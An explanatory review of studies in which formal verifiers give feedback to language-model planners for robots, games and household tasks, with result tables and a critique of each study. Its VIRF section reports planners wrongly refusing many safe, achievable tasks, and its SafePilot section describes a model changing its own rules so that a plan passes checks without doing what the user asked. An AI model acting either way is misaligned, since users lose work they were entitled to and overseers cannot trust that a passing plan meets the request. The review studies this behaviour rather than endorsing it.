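| None | 32 of 65 | 36 (55.4%) |
| Generic rejection | 35 of 65 | 38 (58.5%) |
| Violated requirements | 30 of 65 | 52 (80.0%) |
| Violated requirements and counterexample | 30 of 65 | 64 (98.5%) |

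The counterexample added 18.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10, so it clearly helped. The first row is a poor substitute for fresh retries because Claude's answers hardly varied at temperature zero, and five more attempts corrected the answers to only four questions.

The witnesses that Hall and Eiers print come from another part of their system, which detects ambiguous requirements. One requirement says that the fluid temperature "must be within 33 to 40°C". Claude's translations were inconsistent about whether the endpoints were allowed, and the solver returned 33°C and 40°C as the temperatures where they differed. Claude then added the word "inclusive".

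In the question-answering test, a counterexample can even reveal part of the correct answer. Suppose Claude answers the 43°C question with bypass mode and the alarm but omits disconnecting the dialyser. Every state that satisfies the requirements at that temperature has the dialyser disconnected, so any counterexample must show it disconnected. The repair prompt also lists the conflicts between the counterexample and the previous answer. Since each action is either true or false, the model can infer the correct value from the conflict.

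The list of conflicts may have helped for another reason. Each call to the model starts from scratch, and the repair prompt printed in the paper doesn't include the rejected answer. A model given only a generic rejection therefore can't see the answer it is supposed to repair. This could explain why the generic rejection did hardly better than no feedback.

Hall and Eiers ask whether an answer follows from the requirements, so their counterexample is a state in which the machine behaves *correctly*. A plan verifier instead gives the model a trace in which the robot breaks a rule, and the model still has to work out what the robot should have done. The dialysis questions also concern a single moment, so no earlier step can cause a violation. The jump from 80.0% to 98.5% is good evidence that a model can use a concrete example of correct behaviour, but weaker evidence that it can learn from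 a trace of incorrect behaviour.

### Listing the commands that would have worked

Ray and Goyal's experiment is closer to planning. TextWorld, a program that generates text adventures, produced 50 games, each with three rooms, four objects and a goal that takes two steps to reach. Small models from 2024 wrote plans of up to four commands, and the verifier rejected a plan if the game didn't accept every command or the plan didn't win.

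After an invalid command, the next prompt always included the rejected plan. The rest of the feedback varied:

| Feedback | Qwen: games won | Llama: games won |
|---|---|---|
| Raw error message | 14 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Failing step and rejected command | 18 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| The same, plus up to 12 valid commands, in prose | 35 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| The same, plus up to 12 valid commands, in labelled fields | 36 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

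The list of valid commands accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and the format made no clear difference. The raw message already located the error. In the paper's example it reads "Command 1 is not admissible in the current game state", and the model could look up command 1 (the second command, since numbering starts at zero) in its own plan. The second row of the table therefore added almost no information to the first, and the comparison does not show that locating the error is useless.

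Allowing more attempts did not make up for leaving out the list. On 15 of the games, Qwen won 4 and Llama won 2 with the raw message, whether the limit was four attempts or eight. With the list in labelled fields, raising the limit from four to eight increased Qwen's wins from 11 to 12 and Llama's from 9 to 11. These runs had no randomness in the sampling, but the list also helped when Qwen played 20 games at temperature 0.3. Over three repeats, Qwen won 14 to 16 games with the labelled list and 5 or 6 with the raw message.

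In the paper's example, the list included the command the model needed. The model first planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork, but the second command failed because the chest was already open. One of the 12 commands on the list was "take spork from type 4 chest". The model's new plan was to go east, examine the chest (which was unnecessary), and take the spork using that exact command, which won the game.

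Random guessing from the list could work well in such short games. Suppose the first command is right, the second fails, and the winning command is one of the 12 on the list. If a program filled the three remaining places in each plan with commands it hadn't tried, it would try nine of the 12 in three repairs and win 75% of the time, provided no wrong command spoiled a later one. Qwen won 70% to 72% of all its games with the list. Ray and Goyal didn't test random guessing, so it's hard to say how much the model's judgement contributed.

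The list nearly eliminated invalid commands, but Qwen still had to choose commands that led to the goal. With the raw message, 35 of its 36 failures ended in an invalid command. With the list in prose, only 2 of its 15 failures did. In the other 13, Qwen wrote a plan that the game accepted but that didn't win.

A robot's verifier could produce a similar list by testing every available action against the rules, but the list might not include the repair. In the dead end from the lab example, where the robot can't put the sample down, the list would contain only moves such as going back to storage. The model has to be shown the alternatives that were available before the pick-up. The backward search described for Safety Chip could list them, but by then it would already have found a complete plan.

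### Details about collisions and deadlines

Dai and colleagues' missions involve time and distance as well as order. Their models write rules in signal temporal logic (STL), which extends LTL with numerical quantities and time limits. One program checks whether the plan's task order contradicts these rules, and a second then searches for movements that carry out the plan. If the search fails, the second program reports, for example, which rule the movements broke and which tasks were in progress, or that two simultaneous tasks need the same robot.

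In the paper's example, two trucks have to cross a square with sides of 10 metres, each to the opposite corner. They must drive at the same time, arrive within 20 seconds and stay at least one metre apart. A robot arm then unloads them. Both trucks travel at 1 m/s. The model needed three repairs:

| Plan | Result |
|---|---|
| Drive and unload at the same time | the arm starts before the first truck arrives |
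| Drive straight across, then unload | the trucks meet in the middle |
| Send the second truck on a wide detour | no collision, but its 37-metre route misses the deadline |
| Send both trucks along the edges of the square | both arrive after 20 seconds, at least 7 metres apart |

The detour avoided the flagged collision but missed the deadline, which had been part of the mission from the start. The last repair satisfied both requirements, though with no time to spare.

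To test the feedback, Dai and colleagues used seven scenes with four missions each and ran every mission five times, or 140 runs for each model and version. One version sent failures back to the same places as the full system but told the model only that an error had occurred. Another stopped when the search for movements failed. The table gives the percentage of runs that completed the original mission:

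| Version | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5 | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed feedback | 76.4% | 87.9% | 81.4% |
| "An error occurred" | 65.0% | 63.6% | 58.6% |
| No new plan after a failed search | 42.1% | 54.3% | 50.0% |

Detailed feedback added about 11 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 24 for GPT-5 and 23 for Qwen3.7-Plus. The margin of error for each gap is roughly 10 points, and perhaps more because the runs repeat the same 28 missions. The DeepSeek result could therefore be partly due to chance.

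These averages combine scenes with very different results. In two household scenes, the models did nearly as well without the detailed report as with it. In the scene with the trucks and the arm, GPT-5 completed 85% of its runs with the detailed report and 30% without it. Qwen3.7-Plus completed 19 of 20 runs with it and none without it.

The Qwen result is hard to explain by repeated guessing. The model also completed none of its 20 runs when it couldn't make a new plan after a failed search. Even with a 14% chance of success per planning cycle, it would have failed all 20 of those runs about 5% of the time, and three independent cycles would succeed only about 36% of the time. With detailed feedback, the model succeeded in 95% of runs within three cycles.

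The system's language model writes both the rules and the plan, and can change either when they conflict, so a plan can pass the checks without doing what the user asked. SafePilot's expert review is meant to prevent this. GPT-5 produced movements that passed in 128 of 140 runs, but only 123 of those runs completed the original mission.

Dai and colleagues describe one way this happens. After a collision report, the model may send the trucks one after the other, which is safe but ignores the instruction to drive in parallel. In the example above, the deadline should catch this, because two direct journeys take 28 seconds in total. Without a deadline, nothing would catch it unless the rules also required the trucks to drive at the same time.

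### Feedback and restarts with the same number of attempts

Unlike the three studies discussed so far, Arya and colleagues' study includes a proper comparison with fresh retries. Their simulated robot has to visit three goals in order while avoiding a moving obstacle, and it sometimes slips sideways when it moves. The language model writes an ordered list of rules for choosing a move, such as "take any move that leads closer to the next goal and can't slip into the obstacle's path". The same list has to work on many maps.

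PRISM, a model checker for systems with random outcomes, calculates how likely the robot is to meet each requirement. For example, the robot must have at least an 80% chance of reaching each goal and at least a 70% chance of avoiding the obstacle on the way there. In one failed attempt, the chance of avoiding the obstacle on the way to the first goal was 18.7%. The feedback described a state in which many runs went wrong and identified the rule that had allowed the robot to move down. It also gave the immediate collision risk as 15% for moving up or down and 70% for moving right, with no figure for left. The language model then excluded risky moves from that rule.

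The feedback never states which move is best, although the risks in this state make it fairly clear. Copying that move would help the model little, because it has to write general rules for maps it hasn't seen. The conditions in the rules can contain no numbers except 0 and 1, which makes it hard to write a special case for one location.

For random maps, the model had eight separate chains of up to seven attempts each, with feedback between the attempts in a chain. The restart version made the same number of attempts, all from the original prompt. In both versions, a conventional program then made small edits to the best lists and chose one. The test measured verified coverage, the share of new maps on which the final list met every requirement:

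| Version | Random maps: coverage | Random maps: calls | Patterned maps: coverage | Patterned maps: calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 91.3% | 55.8 | 89.4% | 36.4 |
| Restarts | 77.0% | 56.0 | 75.0% | 42.0 |
| First attempt only | 76.2% | 1 | 43.1% | 1 |

Feedback led by about 14 points on both kinds of map, but Arya and colleagues report a statistically significant lead only on the random ones. Results on the patterned maps varied widely between runs. In a scheduling task based on a Mars rover, feedback and restarts both reached 100%.

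Fifty-five extra attempts without feedback found lists that raised coverage from 50% to 75% on the three maps in each training set, but by less than one percentage point on the random test maps. With feedback, coverage was above 90% on both the training and test maps.

### Why two earlier studies found no such advantage

Arya and colleagues contrast their result with two works that, by their account, found resampling about as effective as feedback at matched budgets. One is the GPT-4 study by Stechly and colleagues. Its results fit that description except in ordinary Blocksworld, where feedback clearly outperformed resampling.

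The other, *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023), tested Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Python programming problems. The model was given a failed test, wrote an explanation of the error and then wrote a new program. The control generated the same total number of programs without repair. For GPT-4 on the harder problem set, the result depended on how the attempts were divided between first drafts and repairs. Ten first drafts with one repair each had 1.05 times the success rate of 20 fresh drafts, while two first drafts with ten repairs each had 0.97 times the success rate of 22 fresh drafts.

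Arya and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the earlier tasks were deterministic and theirs involve chance. I think the quality of the feedback matters more. In the programming study, the model had to diagnose its own error from the failed test, and it often did this badly. When a stronger model wrote the explanation, repair beat fresh drafts at every budget. When human programmers wrote it for GPT-4, the share of repaired programs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. PRISM gives the model an exact diagnosis, including probabilities that a language model would struggle to calculate.

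Passing the verifier also guarantees less for navigation rules than for Python programs. A program that passes all the tests has solved the problem, so generating more programs directly raises the chance of success. But navigation rules that pass on three training maps may still fail on the next one, and restarts can't select for rules that work on maps the verifier hasn't checked.

The models differ too, but repair won't necessarily beat starting again even with a newer model. In *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (2026), a language model wrote programs for numerical mathematics. When it saw the verifier's full measurements of earlier programs, 55.0% of its programs passed, compared with 26.7% when it saw only those programs' structure. After a failure, the verifier accepted 20 of 42 revised programs and 25 of 55 fresh ones, just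 under half in each case. Measurements from many attempts seem to have helped the model even though revising the latest failure didn't. However, the comparison of revised and fresh programs is too small to rule out a difference of up to about 20 points.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) reports that other comparisons at matched budgets have also favored revision in some cases and restarting in others. The earlier work it surveys suggests that revision can fail, possibly because old attempts in the prompt mislead the model or make its new answers less varied. It also cites a result that earlier attempts bring no long-run advantage if the model can't reliably locate its early errors. So for robot plans, feedback about the flagged step may be no better than a restart when the cause lies earlier.

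A loop can combine the two methods. Arya and colleagues' feedback version already does, since each of its eight chains begins with a fresh attempt. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) tests a general schedule for dividing the budget. The schedule starts again after 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2 and 4 attempts, and so on, so most runs are short but a few are long enough for many repairs. In simulations based on 52 earlier runs, its average reward stayed within 1.3 points of that of the best division of the budget, which the researchers could only calculate afterwards.

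## VIRF: explaining the hazard and allowing the planner to give up

In the Mystery Blocksworld example, GPT-4 declared a solvable problem impossible, and the loop kept prompting it for nine more rounds. A household robot needs a way to stop, because people may ask it to do things that no safe plan can achieve. In the Verifiable Iterative Refinement Framework (VIRF), the planner can end the loop by refusing the task. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, combined this option with feedback that explains why a plan is dangerous. (SELP's first author is also called Wu, but this is a different group.)

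### Defining a hazard

VIRF's rules describe dangerous situations, not the order of events. They belong to an ontology, a set of formal definitions of kinds of things and the relations between them. The rule for microwaves is, slightly simplified:

`UnsafeMicrowaveUsage ≡ Microwave ⊓ ∃hasState.On ⊓ ∃contains.(∃hasMaterial.Metal)`

Here ≡ means "is by definition", ⊓ means "and", and `∃contains.X` means "contains at least one X". A microwave is therefore in the unsafe class if it is on and contains something made of metal.

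The verifier also needs a scene description, which lists the objects in the room with their materials, states and positions. A model that reads images writes this description in three passes. It first finds the objects, then records the state and material of each one, and finally works out how they are arranged.

The verifier checks a plan by applying its actions one by one to a copy of the scene description. After each action, a reasoner (a program that derives what follows from a set of facts and definitions) checks whether anything now belongs to an unsafe class. The verdict is safe, unsafe or unknown. A plan with an impossible action also counts as unsafe. The procedure printed in the paper doesn't check the goal, so it would accept an empty plan.

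Most of the 114 rules come from about 40 safety documents, such as official advice on food storage and kitchen fires. Gemini 2.5 drafted 124 rules from them. Over two days, three experts accepted 63 drafts unchanged, edited 29 and rejected 32. A typical edit changed "liquids" to "flammable liquids". The rest of the 114 rules cover common sense and the robot's own actions.

### Soup in a metal pot

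Wu and colleagues' main example is a request to heat soup in the microwave. The soup is in a pot, and the planner puts the pot straight in. A seven-step version of this plan appears in the appendix:

| Steps | Actions | Microwave on | Metal inside | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | find the microwave, pick up the pot, find the microwave again, open it | no | no | no hazard |
| 5–6 | put the pot in, close the door | no | yes | no hazard |
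| 7 | turn the microwave on | yes | yes | unsafe |

The scene description doesn't include the pot's material. The reasoner infers the material from a general statement in the ontology that pots are metal, so it would also flag a glass pot.

The flagged step is step 7, but the cause is the decision to heat the soup in the pot. Deleting step 7 would remove the hazard and leave the soup cold. The report that goes back to the planner has five parts:

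- the failed step, here turning on the microwave
- the rule that the plan broke, with a warning
- a causal explanation: the microwave is on and contains a metal pot
- the objects involved
- a suggested correction

The report then asks for a new plan, or for the answer TASK_ABORT if no safe plan is possible.

In the example, the planner's second plan corrects the cause of the hazard by pouring the soup into a glass bowl and heating the bowl. (As printed, the robot never opens the door or puts down the pot, so the plan is presumably abridged.) In the Blocksworld experiments, VAL's messages named an unmet precondition, and GPT-4 had to find the earlier choice behind it. VIRF's explanation connects the flagged step to the pot. The task requires the microwave to be on and the soup to be inside, so the metal container is the only listed fact the planner can change.

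The suggested correction may reveal even more. The template has a line beginning "A potential way to resolve this is", but the report printed for the soup omits it. If the line read "use a non-metallic container", the planner would only have to find one. The verifier's output format has no field for these suggestions, and Wu and colleagues don't explain how the system produces them. They also didn't test the report without the suggestion, so their results can't show whether the planner reasons from the explanation or copies the repair.

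### Asking the user or giving up

Suppose instead that the soup is in a dish whose material the vision model has recorded as "unknown". The verdict should then be unknown. The system asks the user what the dish is made of, adds the answer to the scene description and checks the plan again.

This design uses the open-world assumption, which treats a missing fact as unknown, whereas classical planners usually treat it as false. In the paper's example, the scene description doesn't record whether the stove works. A classical planner would treat the stove as broken and reject any plan to cook on it, while VIRF can request the missing information.

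However, the open-world assumption doesn't make a verifier cautious by itself. If the scene description left out the dish's material, the reasoner couldn't prove that the dish was metal, so it wouldn't put the microwave in the unsafe class, and the printed procedure would return "safe". VIRF needs a separate rule to catch this, and it has one for running microwaves that contain an object explicitly marked as having unknown material.

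Wu and colleagues tested how VIRF responds to bad information in three altered scenes. In one, a plate was recorded as both plastic and metallic. In another, a spray bottle had unknown contents. In the third, the knife was missing from a task that involved slicing a tomato. VIRF produced no hazardous plan in repeated trials. It responded with a question in the first two scenes, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent about whether it asked or refused in the third. All three errors leave a visible contradiction or gap. If the vision model had confidently recorded a metal dish as glass, the verifier would have found nothing to trigger a question.

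The planner should give up with TASK_ABORT when no plan can satisfy both the user and the rule, such as when the user insists on heating the soup in the metal pot. The system also rejects the task if it runs out of rounds, though the paper doesn't state the limit. Nothing checks the planner's claim that a safe plan is impossible, so TASK_ABORT doesn't prove that the task is infeasible.

Sometimes no plan can satisfy the rules. In another example, bottles of ammonia and bleach stand by a dirty sink, and the user asks the robot to scrub the sink with "the cleaners available". VIRF refuses because the two chemicals produce toxic gas when mixed. But the rule treats ammonia *near* bleach as a hazard, so the kitchen violates it before the robot acts. Read literally, the rule would also block a plan to move one bottle away, because the bottles would still be close together after the robot's first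 step.

The option to give up limits what extra rounds can achieve. Suppose that after each rejection the planner has a chance r of writing an acceptable plan and a chance q of giving up, and that neither chance changes. The probability P of eventually getting an accepted plan satisfies

P = r + (1 − r − q)P, so P = r / (r + q).

For r = 0.4 and q = 0.2, this is 67%, however large the budget. If the planner couldn't give up, it would succeed within five attempts 92% of the time. Feedback can therefore help by improving the next plan, which raises r, or by making the planner less likely to give up, which lowers q.

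### Four rates on 210 kitchen tasks

The main experiment used tasks from *SafeAgentBench*, a household-simulator benchmark. Yin, Pang and colleagues (2024) built it with 450 hazardous tasks, such as putting eggs in the microwave and turning it on, and 300 safe ones. They tested nine planning systems with GPT-4 and gave them no hints about safety. On the hazardous tasks with detailed instructions, the most cautious system refused only 10%. When they added a second GPT-4 step to stop unsafe actions, it also stopped many safe tasks. A useful evaluation therefore has to count both the hazardous tasks a system fails to refuse and the safe tasks it stops.

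Wu and colleagues took the kitchen tasks, corrected faulty instructions and safety labels, and ended up with 210. For example, they relabelled microwaving a whole potato as unsafe because steam can make it explode. They also had an expert check and correct the scene descriptions, so that errors in perception wouldn't affect the results. The planner was Gemini 2.5. They measured:

- **hazardous plans:** the share of final plans that contain an unsafe action (the paper's "hazardous action rate")
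- **goals completed:** the share of tasks in which the robot meets all the goal conditions
- **missed refusals:** the share of unsafe tasks for which the system produces a plan instead of refusing
- **wrong refusals:** the share of safe, achievable tasks that the system refuses

| Version | Hazardous plans | Goals completed | Missed refusals | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 11.9% | 56.8% | 32.7% | 16.5% |
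| One attempt, rules in the prompt | 0.9% | 70.5% | 13.3% | 21.4% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 9.8% | 59.1% | 35.4% | 14.4% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, then one diagnostic report | 0.0% | 76.8% | 10.1% | 14.4% |
| VIRF with bare rejections | 0.0% | 63.4% | 15.9% | 33.0% |
| VIRF with only the rules from documents | 11.0% | 57.8% | 31.9% | 15.5% |
| VIRF with only the hand-written rules | 1.0% | 70.4% | 19.5% | 23.7% |
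| Full VIRF | 0.0% | 77.3% | 12.1% | 20.2% |

The paper doesn't state how many of the 210 tasks were safe, but most of the percentages fit a split of about 97 safe and 113 unsafe. With that split, the full system produced plans for about 77 safe tasks and 14 unsafe ones. Those 91 plans are too few to complete 77.3% of all 210 tasks, so the completion rate presumably refers to the safe tasks.

The clearest test of the explanation is the comparison between full VIRF and the version that rejects plans without explaining why, because both use the same rules, scene descriptions and verifier. The explanation raised completion by 13.9 percentage points and reduced wrong refusals by 12.8. Each figure has a margin of error of 12 to 13 points, so the effect is probably real but could be small.

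Nearly all of the gain seems to come from the planner giving up less often. With bare rejections, the planner completed 63.4% of the safe tasks, refused 33.0%, and produced a plan that missed the goal in the other 3.6%. With explanations, that last share was 2.5%. In terms of the formula above, the explanations may have lowered q, raised r or both, but we can't tell which from the final percentages. The paper also doesn't test fresh retries.

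Gemini also refused 16.5% of the safe tasks in a single attempt, before any verifier feedback. Much of full VIRF's 20.2% may therefore come from the planner's tendency to refuse rather than from the loop.

Putting the rules in the prompt reduced hazardous plans from 11.9% to 0.9%, or from about 14 plans to one. In the Safety Chip experiments, GPT-4 broke a rule in 44% of runs even with the rules in its prompt. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the VIRF results suggest that a newer planner can follow written safety rules fairly well without a verifier.

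### One report or several rounds

The version with one diagnostic report is the most serious challenge to the claim that VIRF needs a repeated dialogue. Wu and colleagues took the tasks that the step-by-step planner had got wrong, had VIRF's verifier write one report for each, and let the planner try once more. This eliminated hazardous plans and raised completion from 59.1% to 76.8%, compared with 77.3% for full VIRF, a difference of less than one task in 97. The planner with the single report also lacked the corrected scene description that VIRF's planner received.

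It had one unfair advantage, because Wu and colleagues needed to know which tasks the planner had got wrong, including safe tasks it had refused, to choose which ones to retry. A robot in a real kitchen wouldn't have this information. But the share of wrong refusals was 14.4% both before and after the report, so there is no sign that retrying reduced them.

Full VIRF averaged 1.1 rounds of correction, which also suggests that later rounds did little. This average covers only safe tasks that the system completed, so it excludes any long runs of rejections that ended in a refusal. It is also unclear how Wu and colleagues counted plans that passed immediately. Gemini completed 56.8% of tasks in a single attempt without feedback. If those counted as zero rounds, the other completed tasks would have needed about four each for the average to reach 1.1. More likely, the average either includes the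 first check or leaves out tasks that needed no repair.

The loop adds a check on the repaired plan. With a single report, no verifier tests the second plan before the robot would carry it out, so the 0% is an observed result on one set of tasks. VIRF is supposed to return a plan only when the verifier has found it safe, which is a good reason to keep the loop even if the planner rarely needs a second explanation.

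Wu and colleagues also tested Qwen-72B, a weaker planner:

| Version with Qwen-72B | Hazardous plans | Goals completed | Missed refusals | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 11.0% | 32.0% | 48.0% | 0.0% |
| The same, then one diagnostic report | 0.9% | 42.0% | 13.2% | 0.0% |
| Full VIRF | 1.3% | 47.6% | 11.5% | 30.1% |

Here the loop completed 5.6 percentage points more tasks than the planner with a single report, but the margin of error is about 14 points. The loop also refused 30.1% of the safe tasks, while Qwen with one report refused none and usually tried something, even if the plan didn't reach the goal. A refusal may be preferable to a failed attempt if the robot only has to avoid harm, but a user who wants the task done might disagree.

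### Unsafe tasks that the planner did not refuse

Full VIRF produced plans for 12.1% of the unsafe tasks, but none of its plans counted as hazardous. This is possible because a planner can answer an unsafe request with a plan that leaves out the danger. If the soup task had been labelled unsafe, the plan with the glass bowl would have counted as a missed refusal. Counting missed refusals this way therefore penalises some of the repairs that VIRF is meant to encourage.

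The same thing happened without a verifier. In a single attempt, Gemini produced plans for about 37 unsafe tasks, but only about 14 of all its plans contained an unsafe action. Some of the others may have been sensible alternatives, and some may have been incomplete. Wu and colleagues don't describe the 14 or so plans behind VIRF's 12.1%, so it's unclear how many should have been refusals.

### What the 0% depends on

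With only the 92 rules from documents, 11.0% of VIRF's plans were hazardous, which is consistent with 13 of 118. A single attempt with no rules produced 14 hazardous plans out of 118. The rules from documents therefore had almost no effect on this benchmark when used alone.

The appendices explain why. About 45% of the hazardous situations in the kitchen tasks involve throwing, breaking, dirtying or dropping something. Safety leaflets rarely forbid these actions, but four of the hand-written rules do. Many of the rules from documents concern dangers that the simulator can't represent, such as a knife that has touched raw meat or a child within reach of a hot pan. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) finds the same limitation more widely, since safety benchmarks for robots and other embodied agents remain concentrated in household simulators.

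Wu and colleagues argue that VIRF needs both sets of rules because the hand-written ones alone left 1.0% of plans hazardous, but that is about one plan out of 96. Adding the rules from documents also improved completion and missed refusals by about seven points each, which is within the margin of error. The argument for including the document rules is sensible, since real kitchens contain raw meat and children, but this experiment provides little evidence for it.

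They also state that the hand-written rules aren't fitted to the benchmark, but the list in the appendix makes this hard to believe. One rule forbids a tomato in a running coffee machine, and another flags any drawer that contains an egg. A third forbids slicing while the robot holds the knife, not for safety but because the simulator can't carry out that action.

Some of the rules are also too broad. One treats any mug or cup in a microwave as dangerous, even if the microwave is off. If a user asks for coffee to be warmed in its cup, the planner has to refuse or use another container. The benchmark could count a refusal as wrong even though the planner followed the rules. The rate of wrong refusals was 23.7% with only the hand-written rules and 15.5% with only the rules from documents, so broad rules may account for part of the full system's 20.2%.

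The 1.3% rate of hazardous plans with Qwen-72B is more puzzling, because the printed algorithm returns a plan only after a "safe" verdict, whichever planner wrote it. The figure is consistent with one hazardous plan out of about 80. Wu and colleagues describe the result as near-perfect safety for a less capable planner, but don't explain how the plan got through. Either the software didn't follow the printed algorithm, or the evaluation counted a hazard that the verifier's rules didn't cover. If the rules had a gap, Gemini may have scored 0% partly because its plans happened to avoid it. Even without a gap, zero hazardous plans out of about 91 is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.

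With the much smaller Qwen-7B, VIRF also produced no hazardous plans, but it completed no tasks and refused 97.9% of the safe ones. Qwen-7B couldn't act on the explanations it was given.

All of these results used scene descriptions that an expert had corrected. On 30 scenes, the automatic descriptions scored 76.3% for identifying objects (an F1 score, which penalises both missed and invented objects). That score doesn't cover materials, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a vision model may confuse glass with clear plastic.

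## SafeInferCom: errors that recur while a reasoning model plans

The verifiers in SafePilot and VIRF check a plan only after the model has finished writing it. Reasoning models do much of their planning before that point, in a long text where they propose steps, question them and try others. A plan may go wrong early in this text and stay wrong, or the model may reach a correct plan and then change it. *SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that checks plans while the model is still reasoning. (Three of the four researchers also built SafePilot.) The system records how the plan changes from one check to the next, and this record shows more directly than a final answer whether the model corrects an error or keeps it.

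### Reading a plan from unfinished reasoning

Reasoning models often write "wait", "alternatively" or "hmm" when they change direction. SafeInferCom treats these words as checkpoints, up to 20 per attempt, and adds one at the end of the reasoning. At each checkpoint it takes four steps:

1. It pauses the model and saves the exact state of the computation, including the random number generator.
2. In a side branch, it asks the same model to write out the actions that its reasoning implies so far. This list should keep any mistakes and leave out alternatives that the model has already rejected.
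3. VAL, the plan validator from the Blocksworld experiments, checks the list.
4. The system deletes the side branch and restores the saved state.

The model then continues as it would have without the check, which lets the researchers observe its unassisted behaviour. VAL classifies each candidate plan as "unsafe", "safe but short of the goal" or "valid". In the main experiments, "unsafe" mostly means that an action is impossible, because the tasks have no rules about the order of events.

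The plan extracted by the side branch doesn't always match the reasoning. Xu and colleagues worked out by hand which actions the reasoning implied at 128 checkpoints from ten problems, and the extracted plans matched those actions 87.5% of the time. GPT-4o, given the same reasoning, matched them only 62.5% of the time, often because it completed the plan with actions of its own.

A misreading can't cause the system to return an invalid plan, because the system returns the extracted list, which VAL has checked. But it can cause a false alarm, in which the model is told of an error in a step it never proposed. At one misreading per eight checkpoints, an attempt with 20 checkpoints would contain two or three misreadings.

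*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system and gives a simplified mathematical model of such errors. If misreadings only hide violations, checking improves the outcome as long as feedback repairs real errors at least as often as the reasoning model does alone. If misreadings also cause false alarms, the benefit also depends on how often unnecessary feedback makes a correct plan wrong. The system misread only 0.04% of the states in maze tasks, though a few moves in a maze are probably easier to extract than a whole plan.

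### Continue, correct, stop or replan

SafeInferCom can also intervene. Suppose that blocks d, a and b form a stack, with d at the bottom, and c stands alone. The goal is to have a on c. The reasoning might go like this:

| Checkpoint | Candidate plan | Verdict | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack a from d, put a on the table | unsafe: b is on a | adds the error to the reasoning |
| 2 | unstack a from d, stack a on c | unsafe: b is on a | adds the error again |
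| 3 | unstack a from d, stack a on c | unsafe: b is on a | asks for a new strategy |
| 4 | unstack b from a, put b on the table | safe but short of the goal | lets the model continue |
| 5 | the same, then unstack a from d, stack a on c | valid | stops and returns the plan |

The feedback is VAL's usual error message. When the same violation appears at three consecutive checkpoints, SafeInferCom uses a stronger prompt to point out the recurring failure and have the model reconsider its whole approach. The earlier reasoning stays in the context. If the model tries to finish with a plan that is unsafe or doesn't reach the goal, SafeInferCom makes it continue.

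The three-in-a-row rule misses errors that alternate, like the two violations in the lab example. If the system treats them as different violations, neither would appear three times in a row.

### Unsafe plans that stay unsafe

Xu and colleagues generated 500 problems, 100 in each of five domains: Blocksworld, Logistics, Depots (trucks and hoists moving crates), Gripper (a robot carrying balls between rooms) and Miconic (a lift carrying passengers). None of the five has dead ends. They used three sizes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, an openly available reasoning model, as planners, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Each attempt could use up to 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words).

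The researchers first let the models work without help and counted revisions. A candidate plan counts as revised if the next candidate changes, removes or reorders any of its actions, but not if it only adds actions at the end.

| Unassisted behaviour | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe candidates followed by a revision | 31.8% | 34.3% | 36.7% |
| Other candidates followed by a revision | 7.8% | 8.2% | 8.9% |
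| Mean checkpoints from an unsafe candidate to a safe one | 4.03 | 3.72 | 3.88 |

Adding actions can't repair an unsafe plan, because the impossible step is still in it, so in nearly two thirds of cases the error was still there at the next checkpoint. In some of these cases, the model may have been partway through a correction, since working one out after writing "wait" may take more than a few words. The models revised unsafe plans about four times as often as safe ones, so they had some ability to detect errors.

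A revision doesn't prove that the model has understood the cause. In the example above, the second candidate counts as a revision because its last step has changed, but the arm still tries to lift a while b is on top of it. A misreading by the side branch can also look like a revision.

The averages in the table suggest that ineffective revisions were fairly common. If every revision had made the plan safe, recovery would have taken about three checkpoints. It took about four, so some revisions presumably replaced one unsafe plan with another.

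Studies of other tasks have found the same weakness. In *Seq@K* (2026), annotators examined 842 revisions that language models made after receiving feedback. They found that 44% addressed all of the feedback, 34% addressed some of it, and 22% were unhelpful. Even a revision that addressed everything could fail by breaking a requirement that the previous attempt had met. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models rarely change direction while reasoning, and that their accuracy is usually lower when they do.

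### Valid plans that disappear

A model that keeps reasoning can also replace a valid plan with an invalid one. To measure this, Xu and colleagues counted how many of the attempts that ended in an invalid plan had a valid candidate at an earlier checkpoint. The 32B model failed 32 of the 100 Miconic problems, and 27 of those failures (84.4%) had an earlier valid candidate.

The problem occurred mostly in Miconic. In the other four domains combined, the 32B model lost a valid plan in only 2 of its 54 failures. The 14B model lost 26 valid plans, 18 of them in Miconic, and the 7B model lost 13, with 8 in Miconic. Xu and colleagues don't explain what is different about Miconic. The token limit can't account for all 27 cases, because 27 attempts that reached the limit would by themselves have raised the Miconic average above the actual 1,872 tokens.

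The "Early" version of the system stops at the first valid candidate but never gives feedback. With the 7B, 14B and 32B models, it solved 13, 26 and 29 more problems than a single attempt, which is exactly the number of lost plans for each model.

It is less clear that the model had settled on those plans before losing them. In the side branch, the model is prompted to write a plan, and it may do some of the planning as it writes. Of the 32B model's 414 successful attempts, 126 had no valid candidate at any checkpoint, including 60 of its 98 successes in Depots. Either the side branches did not accurately reflect the model's reasoning, or the model solved the rest of the problem while writing its final answer. If it can do that in the final answer, it can also do it in a side branch, which would make each checkpoint partly another attempt at the problem, with the verifier picking out the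 successful ones.

Two studies of reasoning on other tasks differ in a way that fits this explanation. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) made models answer from every partial chain of reasoning, much as SafeInferCom does. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, Qwen3's final answer was right in 58.3% of cases. In another 33.3%, its final answer was wrong but it had given the right answer earlier.

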